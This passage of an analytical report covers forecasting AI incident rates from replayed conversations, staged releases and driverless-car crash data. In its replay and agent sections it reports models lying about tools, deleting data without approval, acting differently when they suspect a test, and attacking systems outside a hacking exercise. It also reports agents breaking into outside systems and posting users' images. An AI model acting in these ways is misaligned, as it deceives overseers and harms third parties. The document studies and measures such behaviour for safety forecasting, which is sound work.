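Catastrophic failures could occur at rates far below these limits. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying extra conversations of the riskiest kinds and correcting for their greater share of the sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem with a tool that estimates the probability of rare behaviours and identifies the kinds of prompt that lead to the most severe ones. A developer could also measure elicitation probabilities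 on replayed conversations and extrapolate from those, so that the Gumbel line would at least be based on real traffic.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outsiders cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. These date from 2023 and 2024, when users were talking to much older models. Estimates for the three GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replay also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time.

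*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Its forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. Since the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, that is precise enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to set an insurance premium. The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and has few examples of a model carrying out long tasks.

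Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognise dishonesty. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. An independent forecaster could therefore roughly estimate rates for ordinary chatbots if the developer provides access to the model before release.

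### From a rate to an exposure plan

To get a conditional forecast of incidents, a forecaster can multiply the rate by planned use and by the chance that a bad reply causes harm:

expected incidents = sum over periods of replies × bad replies per reply × harms per bad reply

This formula is an illustration and is not part of either method. The staged release described at the start involves 93 million sessions, or 930 million replies if each session contains ten. The table uses OpenAI's forecast and measured rates for unsafe help with self-harm, and three invented values for how often such a reply leads to a serious injury.

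| | Forecast rate (5.5 per 100,000) | Measured rate (3.7 per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies in the year | 51,150 | 34,410 |
| Injuries, if 1 in 1,000 unsafe replies leads to one | 51 | 34 |
| Injuries, if 1 in 10,000 does | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Injuries, if 1 in 100,000 does | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The error in OpenAI's forecast changes the injury estimate by half, while uncertainty about how often bad replies cause injuries changes it a hundredfold. Neither method measures how often they do, and the rate differs between categories. Calculator hacking, for example, probably injures almost nobody, however common it is. The methods are therefore more useful for comparing two models than for predicting a number of injuries. If a new model gives unsafe replies half as often as the old one, and those replies are just as likely to cause injury, injuries per reply should also halve.

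People give a more capable model different work, and attackers change their prompts until one succeeds. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a small difference between test queries and real ones can make the forecast wrong by any amount if the deployment is large enough. A developer who plans to open a model to new customers therefore needs a separate rate for them, as in the earlier example of existing and new users.

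A replay tests a model with the safeguards it has at the time, but developers often add more at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes a new system that monitors all external use of the model with tools. A forecaster cannot simply assume that a safeguard will reduce the hazard as much as it did for an earlier model. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, a policy requiring the model to ask before risky actions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. The same policy cut the rate for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

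The test results can also change the plan. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed more deception than in earlier models. Because the model never reached the public, nobody can check a forecast of its hazard against real use.

### Agents that act on outside systems

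An agent's behaviour is harder to replay than a chatbot's because each step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model use real tools could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of real tool responses. They tested the simulation by having a judge pick the real transcript from a pair. When the imitating model had all these materials, the judge chose the simulated transcript 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Without the materials, it chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time.

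OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models. Graders flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two counts are independent and Poisson-distributed, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so its rate of misbehaviour in real use could be higher. Leaving out the tasks in which either model showed suspicion gave a reduction of 57%, similar to the 53% across all tasks.

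OpenAI cautions that the result does not directly measure safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ from its employees'. Small differences in a task can matter a lot. In a test included in the system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500. A forecast for "hacking exercises" could be wrong by a factor of 30 if it were based on the wrong instructions.

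The harm also depends on systems that the developer does not control. Engadget lists cases in which OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum, and more than 50 in which they posted users' images on photo-sharing sites. A replay can estimate how often an agent attempts such actions, but it can't measure the damage from each attempt, because a simulated tool has no real victim. That damage depends on how well the other organisation protects its systems and how soon somebody stops the agent.

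## Inference from few or no incidents during a staged release

A developer that first releases a model to a small group will often see no incidents. The usual estimate of the incident rate, incidents divided by uses, is then zero, which is almost certainly too low. Seeing no incidents puts an upper limit on the rate, but how far the developer can safely expand access depends heavily on what it had reason to believe before the release.

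### The rule of three

If the hazard per use is *h*, the chance of no incidents in *n* uses is e^(−*hn*). Setting this chance to 5% gives *hn* = 3.0, so

95% upper bound on *h* ≈ 3/*n*

If no incidents occur in *n* sessions, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate at about 3/*n*. After 1 million sessions without an incident, the bound is 3 incidents per million, which would mean 300 incidents in the next 100 million sessions. The same reasoning gives a bound when a few incidents have occurred.

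| Incidents in the first million sessions | Simple forecast for the next 100 million | Forecast at the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 100 | 474 |
| 2 | 200 | 630 |
| 3 | 300 | 775 |

The 95% means that if the hazard were above the bound, a trial with this few incidents would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the hazard is below the bound.

The rule also assumes that the developer already knows about every incident that has occurred. If only one incident in five is recorded, the bound rises to 15 per million. Incidents can also be discovered late, so a stage that ended last week may have had some that nobody has found yet.

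### How the starting belief changes the forecast

To get the probability that the next stage will be clean, an analyst needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes what they believed about the hazard before the trial. A flat prior treats every hazard as equally plausible. Averaging the chance of *m* more clean uses over the hazards that remain plausible after *n* clean ones gives

∫ e^(−*h*(*n*+*m*)) d*h* / ∫ e^(−*hn*) d*h* = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

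*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the same formula for software that has run without failure. The *Jeffreys prior*, another common choice when an analyst knows little, gives more weight to low hazards and changes the result to the square root of *n* / (*n* + *m*).

| Size of the next stage | Chance it is clean, flat prior | Chance it is clean, Jeffreys prior |
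|---|---|---|
| Same as the clean use so far | 50% | 71% |
| 10 times as large | 9% | 30% |
| 100 times as large | 1% | 10% |

Both priors are standard ways to express ignorance, but their forecasts for a tenfold expansion differ by a factor of three. The choice of prior matters this much because no incidents have been recorded; with many incidents, the two forecasts would be nearly the same.

With a flat prior on the incident rate, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the next stage will have no incidents can make that stage at most one-nineteenth the size of the incident-free use so far. To expand faster at the same confidence, the developer needs evidence from before the release.

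### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can justify a complete prior. An engineer might defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the hazard is below one in a billion", but not a full probability distribution over possible hazards. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only statements like the engineer's. The analyst considers every prior that agrees with those statements and reports the result from the least favourable one.

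Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. They asked how many miles a car must drive without a fatality to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the US in 2013. The assessor starts with two beliefs:

- There is a 90% chance that the car meets its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers.
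- No car can have fewer than one fatality per 10^15 miles, because even perfect software cannot prevent every mechanical failure.

For a clean record, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the engineering goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car much worse than that would probably have had a fatality already, so clean miles would rule it out sooner. The miles needed are then

ln(required odds / prior odds) / (human rate − goal rate)

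Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1. With prior odds of 9 to 1, the answer is 69 million miles. The table's figures for no fatalities are the team's, and those for one fatality come from applying the team's formula to the same claim.

| Method | Millions of miles needed, no fatalities | Millions of miles needed, one fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three and its one-incident version | 275 | 435 |
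| Conservative, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 | 1,560 |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 | 1,960 |

The required mileage falls from 275 million to 69 million almost entirely because of the prior, which leaves the test only to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. The test is easy to pass, since a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality.

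A single fatality greatly increases the required mileage because the assessor's beliefs allow for a nearly perfect car. Under the worst prior after a fatality, a car that meets the goal would have only one fatality per 10^15 miles, so the fatality is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. If the assessor could justify a minimum rate of one per 10^12 miles, the required mileage would fall from 1,560 million to about 920 million. The assumed minimum rate can therefore dominate the result after one incident, even though it hardly matters before then.

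The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the goal. These beliefs never justify confidence that the car is 200 times safer than a human driver, however many miles it drives without an incident.

The worst prior depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one question's worst prior to answer another makes the result too optimistic. A developer planning the next stage wants to know the probability that it will have no incidents, rather than a bound on the hazard. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for that question, including cases with past failures and with beliefs about several ranges of hazard.

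### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use this reasoning to plan a staged release. In their simplest version, the assessor states only the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous flaw and so will never cause an incident. If it does have a flaw, its hazard could be anything. After *n* clean uses, the chance of *m* more is

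(*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−*q*(*n*+*m*))) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−*qn*))

where *q* is the hazard of a flawed system. The method picks the value of *q* that makes the result lowest. The answer depends only on *P* and on the size of the next stage relative to past use.

| Next stage, as a multiple of clean use so far | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance that it is clean |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
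| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

With 92% prior confidence, a developer can make each stage five times as large as all incident-free use so far. The worst case is a flawed system that would cause an average of 0.37 incidents during the past use and 1.8 during the next stage. Such a system has a 69% chance of causing no incidents in the past use and an 84% chance of causing at least one in the next stage.

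If the starting belief is right and the conditions hold, the guarantee limits the chance of an incident in each stage to at most 5%, given that the earlier stages were clean. But a developer with 92% confidence faces at most an 8% chance of any incident even if it releases the model to everyone on the first day, so the clean stage lowers that limit only from 8% to 5%.

Staging helps more by limiting the damage from a flawed model. A model with a hazard of one incident per million sessions would cause about one incident in a trial of 1 million sessions, but about 100 in a full release that reached 100 million sessions before anyone reacted. The people in the first stage still bear the risk, without an earlier incident-free record to reassure them.

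Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to believe that a consumer driverless car has no dangerous flaws, and the same surely applies to a large language model. They suggest treating a very low hazard as zero for a short time. For example, a test car that drives 10,000 km a month and has at most one accident per 100 million km would have at most about a 1% chance of an accident in its first 100 months.

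AI use grows too fast for this approximation to stay accurate for long. In an invented example, a developer is 92% confident that a model causes no more than one serious incident per billion sessions, and makes each release stage five times as large as all previous use combined.

| Clean sessions so far | Sessions in the next stage | Chance of an incident if the hazard is exactly one per billion |
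|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 million | 0.5% |
| 6 million | 30 million | 3% |
| 36 million | 180 million | 16% |
| 216 million | 1.08 billion | 66% |

By the third of these stages, the developer can no longer promise a 95% chance of no incidents, even if its belief about the hazard is correct. It has to make the stages smaller, improve the model, or accept that incidents will happen and forecast how many.

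Growth also shortens the future period for which a clean record supports confidence. With 92% prior confidence and a constant number of vehicles, one clean year supports confidence in the next five years. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, it supports confidence in only about the next 1.45 years. For a system whose use doubles every quarter, the same formula gives about eight months, however long the clean record is.

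Bishop and colleagues consider five vehicles that run for two years without an accident at a restricted site such as a factory or mine. If the fleet stays the same size, that record would support another ten years of operation. If the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, the record supports only ten months. Starting with three a month for the first year keeps this period above 15 months, so a developer can choose a growth rate that leaves enough time to react.

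The prior confidence may be wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that the Ariane 5 rocket's first control system was certain to destroy the rocket, although engineers had developed and checked the system at great expense. Their *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where safety assessments went badly wrong.

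### When clean uses are not independent

The calculations so far treat every use as an independent test. But a million sessions in one week may all take place before attackers discover a new way around the safeguards. If incidents come only from flaws that are discovered occasionally, a quarter without incidents counts as one observation, however many sessions it contains. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of three such flaws a quarter. If each flaw causes ten incidents, the upper bound is 30 incidents a quarter instead of 3.

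Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the conservative method to assessors who doubt that uses are independent. They found that a long clean record can eventually reduce confidence. In an invented example, an assessor is 99% sure that failures are independent and happen once in 10,000 uses on average. The assessor gives the remaining 1% probability to the system failing in 1% of uses overall, but in clusters so far apart that 100,000 clean uses in a row would be unsurprising. Such a run would be very unlikely if failures were independent, so after seeing it the assessor should consider the higher failure rate more likely.

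After 10,000 clean uses, the assessor is still 97% sure of the first explanation. After 100,000, that confidence falls to 0.4%, because an independent system with that failure rate would almost never have such a long clean run. An assessor who also thought a much lower independent rate possible would find the record reassuring, but the conservative method excludes that possibility unless the assessor can defend it.

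The independence assumption does less harm early on. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that results with and without the assumption are almost the same at first and diverge as clean tests accumulate. They diverge later if the assessor started with high confidence. A developer can also reduce the problem by spreading a trial over more weeks, kinds of user and tasks instead of adding more sessions of the same kind.

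### After an update or a change of context

A clean record is direct evidence about only one version of a system in one setting. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that if a test car causes a death, the redesign that follows could make the data on fatalities obsolete. The old record still provides some evidence about the new version if there is reason to believe that the new version is no worse.

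Zhao and colleagues work through an example in which the old version has driven the 69 million incident-free miles needed for 95% confidence, and the assessor wants the same confidence in the new version.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of 1%, the new version needs 19 million miles. With a doubt of 20%, it needs more miles than the old version did, because the assessor's 90% belief in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. If the same design evidence supports the new version directly, starting again would take only 69 million miles.

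AI developers would struggle to justify 99% confidence that an update is no worse in any respect. In the replay study described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lied about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2, although it behaved better in other categories. A developer could compare the old and new versions separately for each type of incident, and reuse the old version's incident record only where tests of both versions support it.

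Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a simpler case, in which the car stays the same and the season changes from winter to summer. The aim is to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 driving situations in summer. In winter, 14% of situations are dangerous, compared with 9% in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter, and 80% confident, for each season, that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 situations.

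In the paper, confidence after 200 clean summer situations is 84.4% without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter situations. The winter record replaces about 120 summer tests, by the paper's estimate.

The paper presents these confidence levels as guaranteed minimums, but the stated beliefs allow lower ones. Without the winter evidence, putting the 20% doubt just above the 1-in-1,000 limit gives 82.7% confidence. With it, a prior that satisfies all three beliefs gives 84.7%. Reusing the winter evidence may therefore add about 2 percentage points instead of 5.5. Either way, 1,000 old tests are equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 new ones. The paper leaves software updates, the more common problem for AI developers, to future work.

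### What a coarse record hides

An incident log may record that a system failed but not how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) tested whether this missing detail affects the assessment of a monitor that can override a driverless car. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that the missing detail makes no difference as long as the monitor has no failures.

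After one failure, knowing its type can greatly increase the number of correct decisions an assessor needs to see before regaining confidence. In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs about 10 trillion more to restore the earlier confidence, about 1,000 times as many as an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed.

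This result assumes that even a good monitor makes each type of error at some minimum rate. Suppose the assessor sets a minimum only for the total error rate. Under the worst prior, a good monitor then never makes the type of error that occurred, so one such error proves that the monitor is not good, and no number of correct decisions can restore confidence. One error in the coarse record doesn't prove this, because it could be the other type, which a good monitor can still make.

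If the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. An AI developer could avoid having to use the lowest value by recording each incident's failure type. They assume that the types are labelled correctly, and their results apply only between significant updates.

### Very low failure rates

Software engineers have long argued that testing alone cannot show that a system is safe enough for the most critical jobs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this standard would fail once in 10 billion hours on average, so the expected wait for one failure would be 1.14 million years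 with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They found that reliability growth curves did not reduce the testing to a practical amount, and noted that a failure rate that changes over time would be even harder to measure.

AI developers can collect evidence much faster because so many people use the same model. At 100 million sessions a day (an invented figure), 30 days without an incident would give a 95% upper bound of one incident per billion sessions. Reaching a bound of one per trillion would take 82 years, and developers replace models long before that. Even the 30-day bound requires 3 billion sessions with the public, so it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

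A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started with no opinion should put the next attempt's chance of success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a developer whose ten releases have all been safe, that is 92%, assuming the next model is similar to the others.

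The main reply to this objection is to combine testing with other evidence and make a more modest claim. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference as a response to the arguments of the 1990s. With confidence bootstrapping, developers then need to support only the claim that the next stage will be free of incidents, which is much easier than supporting a claim of a permanent failure rate of one in a billion.

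Most of the objection still holds. When the next stage is 100 times as large as past use, reaching 95% confidence requires about 95% confidence before the first session. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air". Littlewood and Strigini had already considered strong prior beliefs and doubted that anyone could justify them for complex software.

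Zhao and colleagues see the most hope in a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods. The nearest AI equivalent would be a monitor, a separate program that blocks dangerous actions. But Bishop and colleagues warn that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the system it monitors, so the developer would have to retest the two together for each new model.

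## Driverless cars, where exposure is measured

Driverless cars have better exposure data than any other AI system, because operators count every mile and US law requires them to report crashes. With these data, an analyst can check which incidents a news-based record misses, calculate the hazard per mile, and see how both change when operators take cars off the road.

### California's filings

Companies that test autonomous cars on California's roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Until 2026, they also reported their autonomous miles and disengagements each year. Abraham and colleagues use the collision reports as the closest available approximation to the truth, because the reports do not depend on press interest.

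The mileage reports cover test driving but leave out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) puts test driving at more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies still reported crashes from commercial service, so dividing the collisions by the reported miles would include commercial crashes without the commercial miles and make the cars look more dangerous than they are.

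California rules adopted in April 2026 require crash and mileage data under both kinds of permit. They replace the disengagement reports used for the growth curves described earlier with reports of system failures, stranded cars and hard braking. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions.

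### What the news record misses

Abraham and colleagues compared driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) with DMV collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID listed 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the DMV reports covered up to 22 collisions a month. They also used fixed rules to sort each month into one of six risk phases, based on the level and recent trend of each count.

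| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between monthly counts | 0.12 |
| Highest correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.20, with AIID two months behind |
| Months given the same phase | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance |
| DMV changepoints that also appear in AIID | 2 of 5 |

Neither correlation was statistically significant. The agreement on phases corresponds to a *kappa* of 0.062, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement:

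(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

Part of this mismatch was unavoidable. In 54% of months AIID had no incidents, which puts them in a phase that the DMV series never enters. In the remaining 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance. (These figures use the paper's total of 85 months, although the stated period contains only 74.)

Small counts also limit the correlation. Over AIID's full driverless-car record, the monthly counts have a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. Poisson scatter alone would give a variance of 0.62, so even a perfect measure of the underlying rate would correlate with the counts at only about 0.4. AIID is a poor monthly gauge of collisions, but the comparison does not show how much of the problem comes from journalists' choices and how much from the small number of incidents.

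### Was the rate per mile falling?

Between December 2020 and November 2024, AIID's monthly counts were flat. Incidents per million miles averaged 1.67 and appeared to fall by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the period. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more dangerous cars.

The fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27). If the rate had been constant, chance would have produced a trend at least this steep, in either direction, about 27% of the time. That *p*-value implies a 95% interval from a fall of 0.065 a month to a rise of 0.019 a month.

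The rate also mixes mismatched data, dividing 39 AIID incidents, some from outside California, by 23.4 million miles of testing inside California. Commercial driving grew during these years, so including those miles would probably make the fall steeper. The hypothesis that driving became safer per mile is plausible, but this calculation is weak evidence for it.

### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts must interpret the statistics. To show this, they read the AIID reports without using the DMV data. They left out Tesla's cars, which had human supervision, and looked only at California. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in risk come mainly from changes in miles. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first California incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. In a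 conference abstract, they claim that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

The evidence that the statistics failed is much stronger than the evidence that the experts succeeded. The same team had already analysed the DMV series, so its reading was not blind, and it set no rule for how close a date had to be to count as a match. The DMV changepoints nearest to the two Cruise dates are December 2021 and August 2023, which are six and two months away. But 56 of the 74 months compared lie within six months of some DMV changepoint, so a month picked at random would have a 76% chance of being that close.

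Because of their assumption, the experts also cannot discover that a car has become more dangerous. The team acknowledges that it is identifying changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. A fair test would give incident reports to experts who had not seen the official data, have them commit to dates, and compare the accuracy of those dates with that of random dates and the algorithm's.

### Cruise stops driving

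People can learn things from reading an incident report that a monthly count would miss, as Cruise's exit shows. In August 2023, Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet after its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. On October 2, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company suspended its operations that month.

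Suppose a forecaster in early October had predicted seven Cruise collisions for November, in line with previous months. If Cruise had kept driving as usual, the chance of a month with no collisions would have been about 1 in 1,100. But the drop in collisions described earlier came from the loss of miles, so it isn't evidence against the forecaster's estimate of collisions per mile. The suspension also increased Waymo's share of California's remaining driverless miles, so an industry average that included Cruise would no longer describe the cars on the road.

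Incidents recorded in AIID rose slightly in the six months after the suspension. The rise was not statistically significant, and Abraham and colleagues attribute it to media coverage. Someone watching only AIID would have seen no sign that a major operator had stopped driving.

The August fleet cut may also explain one of the DMV changepoints. The team links the break in August 2023 to Cruise's suspension, but the suspension came two months later, so the cut fits the date better.

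### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its miles and crashes by city. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo takes its crash data from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires, and compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
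|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for Poisson variation in that count of 3, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

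The injury benchmark includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without it, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag benchmark gives almost the same result without such a correction, which makes the overall finding more convincing.

Waymo focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments because its reports include very minor contact. In 41% of its reported crashes, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo (2025) also notes that NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025, which could make counts of minor crashes jump without any change in safety. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment.

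Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles per mile, so the human rate must also count vehicles rather than crashes. The average crash in US police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look 1.8 times safer than they are by Waymo's measure.

Earlier results were similar. After 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study also found that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they count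 a different outcome and run to June 2026.

Waymo's totals combine every software version since the service began, so they are weaker evidence about the current one.

### Changing the mix of miles

An operator can change its average hazard by choosing where to drive, even if each street remains as dangerous as before. The next table gives injury crashes per million miles and each city's share of Waymo's driving. The shares come from comparing the June totals with Waymo's totals for March.

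| City | Waymo rate | Human rate | Share of miles to March 2026 | Share, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 37% | 23% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.67 | 6.71 | 30% | 30% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 23% | 30% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 7% | 10% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 2% | 6% |

In the second quarter, Waymo drove a smaller share of its miles in Phoenix and a larger share in Los Angeles and Atlanta. If each city's rate is held constant, this shift raises the average rate from 0.67 to 0.70 injury crashes per million miles. Over the quarter's 50.7 million miles, the expected number of injury crashes rises from 34 to 35. This change is much smaller than the Poisson scatter of about 6, so a forecaster could safely have ignored it.

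Places that are more dangerous for human drivers are not always more dangerous for the software, and assuming they are would be a bigger mistake. Human drivers have 2.7 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, but Waymo has slightly fewer in San Francisco. Scaling Waymo's San Francisco rate by the human ratio would predict a rate of 0.25 for Los Angeles, less than a third of the actual 0.86.

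Danger also varies within a city. If Waymo drives mostly downtown, comparing it with the average driver in the county would be unfair to Waymo. It therefore divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each one by its own driving:

adjusted benchmark = sum over cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the adjusted human benchmark is 6.2. A Waymo rate of 3.2 would match the unadjusted human average but be 48% below the adjusted benchmark.

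The adjustment does not cover time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does more of its driving at night than other drivers do, the benchmark is too low. The comparison also does not show how the cars would perform in snow, because the five areas it covers get very little.

Weather limits can bias the comparison in Waymo's favour because the human benchmark includes crashes in storms that keep Waymo's cars off the road. According to NHTSA's (2026) record of a recall over flooded roads, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions by April 20, 2026 while it worked on a permanent fix. Avoiding storms prevents crashes, but it does not make the software better at driving in rain.

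Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, puts these influences into a model for insurers:

log hazard = baseline + road and weather effects + city effect + software-version effect + city-and-version effect

The last term allows for an update that helps in one city and hurts in another. Jang demonstrated the approach on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. Even with that many crashes, each city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46 in its estimate, and the average across cities received the rest. Pooling the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately. A company entering a new city has no local record, so its forecast must rely entirely on data from elsewhere.

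### Waymo leaves the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A Waymo engineering director said that collisions are more severe on freeways because of the higher speeds (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It resumed the rides in July.

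The fix did not last. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 more entries into closed freeway lanes from October 1 onward. Three happened on November 9, three days after Waymo restricted its operations to keep cars away from closures. If the other eight all came before the restriction, then at the old rate the next five days would have had 1.1 entries on average, and three or more about 10% of the time. The restriction had not solved the problem, but the three entries do not show that it made matters worse.

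On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five markets that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It also recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

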